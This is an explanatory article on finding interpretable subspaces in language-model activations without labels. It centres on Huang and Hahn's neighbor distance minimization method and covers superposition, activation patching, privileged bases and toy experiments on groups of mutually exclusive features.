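# Finding Interpretable Subspaces in Neural Network Representations Without Labels

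## Activations, features and interventions

A neural network that processes text turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers and changes that list layer by layer until it reaches a prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent and how the network computes with them. An interpretable subspace is a part of the space of possible lists that holds one describable kind of information, such as which word came just before. Researchers have mostly found these subspaces by deciding in advance what to look for and collecting labelled examples of it. Others try to find them without labels, using only the numbers.

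*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) examines the phrase "under a", about 118 tokens (words or word pieces) into a text on licences and permissions. At the token "a", GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, holds a list of 768 numbers. Because "a" can precede almost any noun, predicting a word like "licence" requires this list to encode the previous token, the position in the text and the topic as well as the current token. Huang and Hahn conclude that the network keeps these four kinds of information in separate subspaces rather than blending them, and that their method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), finds those subspaces from the numbers alone, without labels.

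### Vectors inside a transformer

A vector is a list of numbers, and an activation is the vector that a network produces at one layer and token position for one input. If activations had three numbers instead of 768, the activation at "a" might be (5, 0, 2). Each number is a coordinate. Three coordinates specify a point in ordinary space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, and the explanations that follow use the geometry of these arrows.

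A direction is an arrow of length 1. It need not run along a coordinate axis; for example, u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) mixes the first two coordinates. The dot product of the activation and u measures how far the activation reaches along u. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 3. Multiplying u by 3 gives (1.8, 2.4, 0), the projection of the activation onto u. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. For example, u and v = (−0.8, 0.6, 0) are orthogonal because their dot product is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

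A subspace is the set of all vectors you can make by adding multiples of some chosen directions. For example, u and the third axis, (0, 0, 1), span a tilted plane. The projection of (5, 0, 2) onto that plane is (1.8, 2.4, 2), and the remainder is (3.2, −2.4, 0), which lies along v. The two pieces are orthogonal and add up to the original vector, so the split doesn't lose or double-count anything. You can't tell from the first coordinate alone, which is 5, that 1.8 of it belongs to one subspace and 3.2 to the other.

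GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The activations of most interest in a transformer form the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. It starts as a vector for the token itself, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is the only way for layers to exchange information. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the stream as a sum, where the state after any layer equals the initial state plus all the updates so far.

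Attention heads and MLP layers make the updates. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives a weight to the current position and each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, multiplies the sum by a learned matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer works on one position at a time. It computes many weighted sums of the vector's coordinates and passes each through a simple nonlinear function, which in the most basic version replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting values are the layer's neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its value.

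In three dimensions this might go as follows. Let "under" start as (2, 0, 0) and "a" as (1, 0, 0), so that the first coordinate identifies the token. At "a", a head puts weight 0.9 on "under" and 0.1 on "a", reads the first coordinate and writes what it gets into the second. It therefore adds (0, 1.9, 0), because 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. One neuron of the MLP layer then sums the first two coordinates, subtracts 2 and writes the remaining 0.9 into the third. The stream at "a" now reads (1, 1.9, 0.9): the current token, a slightly smudged copy of the previous one, and a signal that responds to the two together. (Real transformers also rescale the vector before each layer reads it, which the example leaves out.)

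The example gives every item its own coordinate only to make it easy to read, and a trained network need not do the same. Elhage and colleagues point out that layers can send different messages to different later layers by storing them in different subspaces, and that a single head works with a comparatively small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. But space in the stream is limited. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

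### Features and superposition

An item of information in an activation is usually called a "feature", but the term has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, and a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They prefer the third, though they admit that it is slightly circular. For most purposes, a feature can be defined as a property of the input that the network represents.

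According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. If "the text is about licensing" has the direction u from above and is present with strength 3, it contributes (1.8, 2.4, 0) to the activation. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The simple form of the hypothesis does not cover every case, as some features seem to need more than one dimension. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), gives the example of the days of the week and the months of the year, which lie on circles.

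A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually orthogonal directions, but for vastly more that are almost orthogonal. In superposition, a network uses these almost orthogonal directions to store more features than it has dimensions. In the 2022 toy experiments, a small network had to compress several features into fewer numbers and then recover them. When it had to compress five features into two numbers, the solution it learned depended on how often the features occurred. If the features were always present, it represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. If each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

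The pentagon, in which five arrows of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart each represent a feature, shows both why superposition works and how it fails. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the dot product of the resulting vector with each arrow gives a score of 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two far arrows. The scores for the four inactive features are interference. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes the harm to positive interference, and the arithmetic supports this. Setting negative scores to zero removes the −0.81s, but removing the 0.31s requires first subtracting 0.31 from every score, which also lowers feature 1's score to 0.69. Slightly longer arrows and a correspondingly larger subtraction restore that score to 1.

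When features 1 and 3 are active together, their arrows add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along arrow 2. Feature 2 scores 0.62, while features 1 and 3 score only 0.19 each, so after the same subtraction only feature 2 remains, even though it was inactive. Huang and Hahn illustrate a failure of this kind to argue that superposition loses information when certain features are active together. When neighbouring features such as 1 and 2 are active together, each scores 1.31 and both remain after the subtraction. The loss therefore depends on which features occur together and how often.

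These results come from a very small network trained on synthetic data. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a later theoretical treatment, presents its diagram of when superposition arises only as a conceptual map. But superposition would explain why single neurons in real networks often respond to several unrelated things.

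### Patching and circuits

Reading an activation can show that it contains some information. Whether the rest of the network makes any use of that information is a separate matter, and the standard way to find out is to change the activation and watch the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the technique with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

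1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the scores it gives to "Rome" and "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Louvre is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, except that the researcher overwrites one chosen activation with its saved Louvre value and lets the model carry on from there.

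Suppose "Rome" scores 4 points higher than "Paris" in the clean run and 1 point higher in the patched run. The patch has an effect of 3 points, so the chosen activation must have carried information about the landmark that later layers used. One can also replace only the activation's projection onto a single subspace and leave the rest of the vector unchanged.

Patching measures the effect of the difference between two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines which components the experiment can detect. The Louvre prompt changes the landmark but keeps the language and sentence form fixed, so components that handle English grammar will show no effect, however much they matter. An experiment that used an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead detect components that track the language.

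Experiments like these are the main way of finding circuits. A circuit is the set of model components, and the information passed between them, that carries out a particular task. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a small hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Patching corrupted values into the clean run tests which parts are necessary, which in this example are the head, the neuron and both word vectors. Patching clean values into the corrupted run tests which parts are sufficient to restore the answer. This second experiment finds only the neuron and misses most of the circuit, because restoring the copied "Nobel" doesn't help while "Peace" is still wrong.

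Patching provides the best causal evidence that the field routinely uses, but the results need careful interpretation. Some models have backup heads that take over when a patch disables the main one, which makes the main head look less important than it is. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and corruption method could change the conclusions, and gave tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model into states unlike those in normal operation.

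### Which unit to study

Researchers have tried several kinds of units as the boxes in a circuit diagram. Neurons are the obvious choice because they are already there and can be tested one at a time. But one neuron might respond to capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers alike, to use an illustration from Mueller and colleagues. Using sets of coordinates doesn't solve this problem. A vector of 768 numbers has about 10²³¹ such sets, far too many to search, and a feature that isn't aligned with the coordinate axes, like u above, still wouldn't match any of them cleanly.

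Whole components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, are few and are part of the model's actual computation. Patching can show that a head matters for a task. But the head's output is a vector with many dimensions that usually serves several functions, so patching the whole head doesn't show what information it passed on. Huang and Hahn note that researchers have to design special prompts for each aspect of the input to find this out, or use less reliable clues such as attention weights.

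A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that looks for features directly by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the use of many directions at once. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such dictionaries for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 entries, with a target of about 80 or 160 active at a time. People can often infer an entry's meaning from the texts that activate it. However, the dictionary does not group related entries. "The previous token is *under*" and "the previous token is *of*" could appear as two unrelated entries, with no sign that they are values of the same variable. A circuit built from such entries also describes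 only one input at a time, because the next input activates different ones. A bigger dictionary may also break a stable feature into finer pieces, which He and colleagues suggest as one reason their larger dictionary performed less reliably on attention outputs.

A subspace of several dimensions could hold all the values of "previous token" at once. There is evidence that language models contain some such subspaces. *Talking Heads* found that layers in two models write into small subspaces that later layers read, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2 that helps suppress certain items from the context. These subspaces are hard to find. The best-known method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the subspace that matches a variable the researcher has specified in advance, so it cannot discover variables that nobody thought to specify. Huang and Hahn raise this criticism while proposing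 a rival method, but Mueller and colleagues had described the same gap a year earlier, noting that locating a subspace typically takes a specific hypothesis, labelled data, or enough computing power to cluster smaller units.

### What it means to keep information apart

Without labels, a method needs other evidence that two subspaces hold different information, and statistics are the natural source. Entropy measures how uncertain one is about a quantity before seeing it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely tokens has 3 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. Activations vary continuously, and their entropy is higher when the points are more widely spread.

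Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If learning the previous token always cuts eight equally likely candidates for the current token down to four, the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2, and the mutual information is 1 bit. Mutual information is zero when the two quantities are independent. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it detects any kind of dependence, including nonlinear dependence.

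Two subspaces with little mutual information are good candidates for storing different variables. Their mutual information is unlikely to be exactly zero, because the variables themselves can be correlated. In English, for example, "under" is often followed by "a" and seldom by "of", so subspaces that separately stored the previous and current tokens would still have some mutual information.

These tools let us split the puzzle of "under a" into three questions. The first is whether natural subspaces exist. Any division of the 768 dimensions produces subspaces, so "natural" has to mean that a few divisions separate the information far better than the rest. The second is whether a method can find them without labels. Even if they exist, a search could miss them or settle on a tidy division that has little to do with how the network works. The third is whether they are variables, meaning quantities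 that take different values on different inputs and that later computation uses. A subspace might encode the previous token clearly even though no later layer uses it.

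## Subspaces that do not follow the coordinate axes

To search for a natural division of an activation space, one first needs a way to describe all the possible divisions. The simplest kind sorts the coordinates into groups, for example the first 128 of GPT-2 Small's 768 coordinates, then the next 96, and so on. The resulting subspaces run along the original axes and are called basis-aligned. Grouping coordinates cannot produce tilted subspaces, such as the plane in three dimensions spanned by u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the third axis. Tilted subspaces can be described by first rotating the whole space until they line up with the axes and then grouping the coordinates as before.

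### Rotating and cutting

Huang and Hahn define a partition as an orthogonal matrix R together with a dimension configuration, a list of block sizes d₁ to d_S that add up to the total number of dimensions d. The rows of an orthogonal matrix have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so multiplying by it rotates or reflects the space without changing lengths or angles. To split an activation h, they compute Rh and cut the result into consecutive blocks of the given sizes.

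Suppose the rows of R are u, the third axis and v = (−0.8, 0.6, 0). Each new coordinate is the dot product of the activation with one row, so the earlier activation (5, 0, 2) becomes Rh = (3, 2, −4). With block sizes 2 and 1, the first block (3, 2) gives the position within the tilted plane and the second block (−4) gives the position along v. The rotation leaves the squared length unchanged at 29.

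This recipe covers every split of the space into mutually orthogonal subspaces. Given such a split, we can choose perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace and stack them all as the rows of R. Rows from the same subspace are perpendicular by choice, and rows from different subspaces are perpendicular because the subspaces are, so R is orthogonal. Conversely, any orthogonal R and any list of sizes produce such a split. The basis-aligned splits are the ones you can get from an R that only reorders the coordinates.

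### What the rotation leaves open

Many matrices describe the same split. Any other pair of perpendicular directions in the tilted plane could replace u and the third axis. The block (3, 2) would become a different pair of numbers, but the plane and the information in it would stay the same. A single coordinate inside a block therefore has no meaning of its own, and two researchers who found identical subspaces could publish very different matrices.

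Projections avoid this problem because a rotation inside a block leaves them unchanged. Let R_s be the rows of R that belong to block s. The matrix P_s = R_sᵀR_s, where ᵀ means exchanging rows and columns, projects any vector onto subspace s. A rotation Q inside the block replaces R_s with QR_s. Since QᵀQ is the identity, (QR_s)ᵀ(QR_s) = R_sᵀQᵀQR_s = R_sᵀR_s = P_s.

The same reasoning gives the number of free parameters. An orthogonal matrix has d(d − 1)/2 parameters, one for each pair of axes. Rotating two axes within the same block doesn't change the subspaces, so only pairs from different blocks count, and the total is the sum of d_s·d_t over all pairs of blocks. In three dimensions with blocks of sizes 2 and 1, the total is 2, because it takes two angles to aim the line, and the plane is then fixed at right angles to it.

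For the activations after layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, counting from 0, Huang and Hahn's method produced 13 blocks: one of 128 dimensions, two of 96, four of 64 and six of 32. A rotation of 768 dimensions has 294,528 parameters. Of these, 28,288 only rotate axes within blocks, and the remaining 266,240 determine the split. With so many parameters, a search might find a split that scores well by chance, so any result needs to be compared with other splits into blocks of the same sizes.

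Mathematicians call the set of all splits with given block sizes a flag manifold. *Optimization on flag manifolds* (2019) describes each split using nested subspaces. Each block is the part of a subspace that is at right angles to the next smaller one. The set is smooth and connected, so small steps can lead from any split to any other. A computer can therefore search by adjusting R gradually, as NDM does, though it can still get stuck before it reaches the best split. The block sizes are whole numbers, so choosing them needs a separate procedure.

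### Replacing one subspace

With a partition in hand, patching a single subspace takes only a few steps. Huang and Hahn rotate the clean and the corrupted activation, overwrite block s of the clean one with block s of the corrupted one, and rotate the result back. In terms of the original coordinates, the patched activation is

h_clean + P_s(h_corrupt − h_clean).

The formula takes the difference between the two activations, keeps only the part that lies in subspace s, and adds it to the clean activation.

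Suppose the clean activation is (3, 1), the corrupted one is (1, 5), and the subspace is the line along (1, 1)/√2. The corrupted activation minus the clean one is (−2, 4). Its dot product with the direction is 2/√2 = √2, so its projection is √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1), and the patched activation is (4, 2). Moving along this line changes the sum of the two coordinates but not the first coordinate minus the second. The patch therefore raises the sum from 4 to 6, its value in the corrupted activation, and leaves the first coordinate minus the second at 2.

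Swapping a single coordinate changes both the sum and the difference. Taking the first coordinate from the corrupted run gives (1, 1), with a sum of 2 and a difference of 0. Taking the second gives (3, 5), with a sum of 8 and a difference of −2. If later layers read the sum and the difference, both swaps feed them values that neither input produced. An experimenter who only swapped coordinates would see the output change each time and could conclude that each coordinate was a meaningful unit.

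Patching every subspace at once reproduces the whole corrupted activation, because the projections P_s add up to the identity. The effects of the separate patches on the model's output may not add up, since later layers are nonlinear. The vector (4, 2) combines a sum and a difference that both occurred, but neither input produced that vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the same replacement formula to show how a patch can mislead by pushing a normally dormant direction to values outside its usual range.

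### Whether the original axes are special

Searching for subspaces that do not follow the coordinate axes would be unnecessary if networks already kept separate information on separate axes. In an early test, *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) examined 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier that they had trained to recognize places. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% of its values, and compared these regions with human labels for objects, materials, colours and so on. They counted a unit as a detector if its regions overlapped enough with those of one concept. They then applied a random rotation and scored the new coordinates in the same way.

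The rotated coordinates matched 80% fewer concepts than the originals, and partial rotations gave intermediate results. The rotation destroyed no information, because a network can undo it and then continue exactly as before. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, repeated the full rotation on AlexNets trained on two other image collections and again found a large drop. If interpretable directions were everywhere, the rotated coordinates should have matched about as many concepts as the originals, so the axes of that layer were special. One plausible reason is that AlexNet applies a nonlinear function to each unit's value separately, and not to the values along tilted directions.

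Even in image models, single axes explain only part of the representation. In *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) found that individual features accounted for less than 20% of the representation space in the models they studied, and that groups of features were easier to interpret.

In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is unexpected because layers read from the stream and write to it through learned matrices, which can pick out a tilted direction as easily as an axis. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix to compensate, and get a model with the same outputs. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) start from this argument in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, which implies that the original axes should be no different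 from random ones. In the 200-million-parameter model they trained, a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280.

Their main measure was kurtosis, which shows how far a few extreme values dominate a list of numbers. Numbers drawn from a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3, whereas a list of 99 values of plus or minus 1 and a single 10 has a kurtosis of about 25. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation should look like draws from a bell curve. The actual kurtosis was far above 3, and after a random rotation of the same activations it was almost exactly 3. (A value of 3 would not prove that the axes are ordinary, since the features themselves might follow bell curves.)

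Elhage and colleagues then tested whether the model needed its special axes. They first replaced the normalization step, the only operation in the forward pass that depends on the axes, with a version that does not. Rotating the resulting model barely changed its loss (its prediction error). They also trained a model with a different random rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. It learned just as well as the ordinary model, and its residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3. The special axes are therefore a side effect of training. By elimination, the most likely cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm. Adam scales each parameter's update by that parameter's past gradients, so it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

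Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the suspicion directly by training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred axes. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The evidence is strong for that small model. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) also found lower kurtosis with Muon, another training algorithm, than with Adam on four benchmarks, but the differences were small.

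Outliers show that some coordinates are unusually large, but not that each holds one kind of information. In GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn compared blocks cut along the original axes with blocks cut along random ones, measuring how concentrated the effect of patching a known piece of information was in a few blocks. On their scale from 0 (evenly spread) to about 1, both kinds of blocks averaged 0.21. Random rotation therefore made no difference on average, whereas it ruined the detectors in AlexNet, although the two tests measure different things.

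Huang and Hahn describe the original axes of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger open model from Alibaba, as "quite special", because dividing the space along them without any rotation already gives many blocks with little mutual information. They do not explain why. However, low mutual information was not enough to make these blocks useful units. In an experiment that set a fact the model had learned in training against a false statement in the prompt, patching them tended to disturb the use of both sources, whereas some of the blocks that NDM found affected only one. The original axes also matter as a starting point for the search. In a variant of NDM that splits the space in two, a division into 25% and 75% gave quite different results from one into 75% and 25%, even though both allow the same pairs of subspaces.

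### Ranking directions by variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the most familiar way to choose new axes without labels. Its first axis is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later axis is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions form the rows of an orthogonal matrix, so PCA combined with a list of block sizes defines a partition in the sense above.

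Variance is a poor guide to which directions belong together. Suppose one variable occupies two dimensions with variances 10 and 1, and a second variable occupies two others with variances 9 and 0.5. PCA ranks the four directions 10, 9, 1, 0.5. Splitting this list in the middle groups 10 with 9 and 1 with 0.5, so each block mixes the two variables even though PCA found the right directions. If two directions have equal variance, PCA cannot distinguish them from any rotation of the pair in the plane they span.

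Huang and Hahn's measurements after layer 6 of GPT-2 Small show the same weakness in a real model. They grouped the 32 directions of greatest variance into one block, which held about 78% of the total variance. They then patched each block with activations from a sentence in which two names were swapped. The high-variance block accounted for only about 4% of the effects summed over all blocks, while the 192 directions of least variance accounted for 28%, despite holding only about 2% of the variance. Part of this gap arises because the low-variance block has six times as many dimensions. The effects per dimension were nearly equal, even though the high-variance block held about 35 times as much variance in total.

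High-variance directions can still be a useful place to start. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors Through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) begin with such directions and refine them by clustering. They report that most of the resulting concepts are easy for people to understand.

### How much subspaces overlap by chance

Comparing a partition's blocks with other subspaces, such as the one an attention head writes to, requires a measure of overlap. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use the trace of PP′, where P and P′ are the two subspaces' projection matrices and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is 64 for two identical 64-dimensional subspaces and 0 for two orthogonal ones. If both subspaces are spanned by coordinate axes, the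 score is the number of axes they share.

Unrelated subspaces score ab/d on average, rather than 0, where a and b are their dimensions and d is the dimension of the whole space. Suppose the first subspace has a random orientation and the second is fixed. Averaged over all orientations, the random projection P is the same in every direction, so its average must be a multiple of the identity matrix, cI. The trace of P is always a, and the trace of cI is cd, so c = a/d. The average overlap is a/d times the trace of the fixed projection, which is b, giving ab/d. For subspaces of equal size, *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) proves the same result as a fraction of the maximum overlap, and finds that simulated random subspaces in 2,048 dimensions agree with it.

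For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the expected overlap is 64 × 64/768 ≈ 5.3 out of 64, or about 8%. The subspaces almost certainly share no direction, so the 8% comes from many directions that are slightly aligned with each other. A larger block overlaps more by chance, so on average 17% of a head's subspace would lie in a random block of 128 dimensions. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies the same argument to data, where a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains on average k/d of the total variance.

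These are averages, and to judge whether an overlap of, say, 12% is unusual, we also need to know how much the overlap varies among random pairs of subspaces. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore compare the overlaps between heads with the full distribution of overlaps between random subspaces.

### What orthogonality rules out

The blocks of a partition have an overlap of exactly 0, far less than expected by chance, but a network need not arrange its information this way. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, each writing to a 64-dimensional subspace, and only 12 subspaces of that size can be mutually orthogonal in 768 dimensions, so many of the heads must write to overlapping subspaces.

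No choice of R can separate variables stored along directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose a network stores a along (1, 0) and b along (0.6, 0.8). The activation is then (a + 0.6b, 0.8b). Cutting along the original axes isolates b in the second coordinate but leaves a mixture in the first. Rotating so that one axis is (0.8, −0.6) makes that coordinate 0.8a, which isolates a, but the other coordinate becomes 0.6a + b. At least one of the two blocks always contains both quantities, so patching it changes both. Whitening, a rescaling applied before the rotation, can make some such directions perpendicular.

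The number of subspaces is also limited, because their sizes must add up to 768. There can be at most 768 subspaces, or 24 if each has at least 32 dimensions, the smallest size Huang and Hahn use. Features can still outnumber dimensions, because each subspace can hold many features in superposition. But a partition rules out superposition between subspaces, in which whole variables share dimensions.

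Linear subspaces also cannot always separate quantities encoded in curved structure. Suppose a network places the months on a circle, where the angle encodes the month and the distance from the centre encodes something unrelated, such as how strongly the text implies that month. A two-dimensional block can hold the entire circle, but it cannot be split into one subspace for each quantity, because both coordinates depend on both quantities however the plane is rotated. A partition also divides every activation in the same way, whereas a network might arrange its information differently for different inputs, which more local methods try to accommodate. Huang and Hahn list their assumption of strong orthogonality among the possible reasons why some of their smaller subspaces have no clear interpretation.

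## Why a network might keep information in separate subspaces

Huang and Hahn expect different kinds of information to occupy perpendicular subspaces because features of different kinds can occur together. For example, "the previous token is *under*" rules out "the previous token is *of*" but can occur with almost any topic. They argue that training puts features that rule each other out in shared dimensions and features that occur together in perpendicular ones. If so, an activation space naturally divides into one subspace for each set of mutually exclusive features.

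### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that mutually exclusive features can share dimensions with little interference. Suppose a network stores the language of a text, English or French, and its register, formal or informal. It can represent English as the vector (1, 0), French as (−1, 0), formal as (0, 1) and informal as (0, −1). A formal English text then has the activation (1, 1). Its dot products with the four vectors are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and setting the negative ones to zero leaves only the two correct features. The same method works for the other three combinations, so four features fit into two dimensions without loss.

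Features that occur together, by contrast, interfere if they share a dimension. If French and formal swap places among the same four arrows, formal becomes the opposite of English, and French the opposite of informal. A formal English text and an informal French one then both have the activation (0, 0), so later layers cannot distinguish them. Partial overlap also causes errors. Subtracting a constant removes small false scores, as in the pentagon, but it cannot correct the score of a present feature when another feature shifts it by a varying amount.

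Huang and Hahn then assume that features come in groups. At most one feature in a group is present at a time, and different groups vary independently. They think such groups are pervasive. For example, the subject of a sentence cannot be both Alice and Bob, and the sum of two digits cannot be both 5 and 6. These examples are plausible, but they are not measurements. They also support mutual exclusion within groups better than independence between groups, since the previous token and the current token, for example, are correlated.

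Each group should therefore get its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, with superposition inside it. This conclusion also requires enough dimensions for all the groups, which a real network may not have.

### Exclusiveness and sparsity

In the 2022 toy experiments, superposition appeared when features were sparse, meaning rarely present. Huang and Hahn suggest that mutual exclusiveness may be the more fundamental condition. In the example above, the network would lose no information even if each feature were present in half of all texts. Two features that each occur in 1% of texts are sparse, but if they always occur together with equal strength, storing them as opposites makes them cancel out, and the network loses both.

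Mutual exclusivity and sparsity are hard to separate in large groups of features, because 20 mutually exclusive features can be present at most 5% of the time on average. A fair test must therefore compare pairs of equally sparse features that differ only in whether the two features can occur together.

### Feature groups in a small network

Huang and Hahn ran such a test on the kind of network used in the 2022 experiments. Its input x is a list of 40 feature strengths, and it computes

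h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where h has only 12 numbers and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the arrow for one feature. To reconstruct a feature's strength, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's arrow, adds a learned constant from b and applies ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ close to x.

The 40 features form two groups of 20. In each training example, each group has a 25% chance of being inactive. Otherwise, one of its features, picked at random, is active with a strength between 0 and 1. Each feature is therefore active in 3.75% of examples. Two features from the same group are never active together. Features from different groups are independent, so any given pair of them is active together in about 0.14% of examples.

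After training, 5.9% of the variance in the features remained unexplained. Arrows from the same group overlapped, and arrows from different groups were perpendicular. All the features were equally sparse, so sparsity cannot account for the difference. Nor can chance, because random arrows of length 1 in 12 dimensions typically have dot products of around 0.29, positive or negative. (NDM can recover the two groups from h alone.)

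Huang and Hahn repeated the experiment with other settings:

| Group sizes | Dimensions | Chance that a group is silent | Variance unexplained | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 12 | 0% | 2.8% | Groups perpendicular |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 25% | 5.9% | Groups perpendicular |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 50% | 2.8% | Groups largely perpendicular |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 75% | 3.5% | Some overlap between groups |
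| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 10 | 25% | 16.6% | The two groups of 15 share dimensions |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 12 | 25% | 6.6% | Groups perpendicular |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 16 | 25% | 1.6% | Features also separate within groups |
| 80, 80 | 32 | 25% | 2.5% | Groups perpendicular |
| 40, 80, 120, 160 | 64 | 25% | 3.3% | Groups perpendicular |

The original run did worse than the other three with two groups of 20. One possible reason is that each group took up only five dimensions, which left two of the 12 unused.

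Overlap between groups appeared when each was inactive 75% of the time. Both groups are then active in only 6% of examples, compared with 56% in the original run, so sharing dimensions rarely causes a conflict. This fits the argument, but it also means that how close the subspaces are to perpendicular depends on how often both groups are active together. A network gains little from keeping two variables perpendicular if they seldom matter at the same time, such as one used for program code and one used for poetry.

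With four groups and only ten dimensions, the two groups of 15 ended up in the same dimensions. All four groups were active equally often, but each feature in a group of 15 was present 5% of the time, compared with 15% in a group of 5. Huang and Hahn attribute the sharing to this lower frequency. Sharing came with a much larger error, so it was a response to having too few dimensions. A real network that tracks more variables than its dimensions can hold separately might also put whole variables in superposition.

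With 16 dimensions, features instead spread out even within their groups. Exclusive features thus share dimensions only because space is short. When they have room to separate, right angles no longer mark the boundaries between groups.

### Features with several dimensions

A different line of work asks when several dimensions belong together as one feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to every input in some set, and say that it is active on that set. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of these vectors splits them into two parts that meet at least one of these conditions:

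- The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude might be an example, because a place has both but neither predicts the other.
- The parts are never active together. An example is a dog's breed, if each breed has its own axis.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either.

Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also use two graded measures. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. For a two-dimensional feature, they estimate the mutual information at 1,000 angles. The mixture index is the largest share of points that can fit in a narrow band whose half-width is a tenth of the points' typical distance from its centre line. A feature is a good candidate for being irreducible if its separability index is high and its mixture index is low.

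Huang and Hahn write that each of their feature groups can be seen as one irreducible feature. This does not fit the strict definition, because a group of mutually exclusive values, each with its own axis, is the standard example of a reducible feature. Under the graded measures, a group looks more like a single feature the more tightly the network packs its values into shared dimensions. If seven equally common values lie on seven separate axes, 86% of the points are at zero on any one axis. When the values are instead spaced evenly around a circle, any one line contains at most two of the seven, or 29% of the points.

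To search for such features, Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders into clusters of similar directions. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from its directions alone and computed the two indices on two-dimensional projections of these. In GPT-2, three clusters arranged the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 clusters on a combination of the two indices. Engels and colleagues had already picked them out by eye, so the ranking shows that the indices agree with human judgement in these cases, but not that they reliably find interpretable features.

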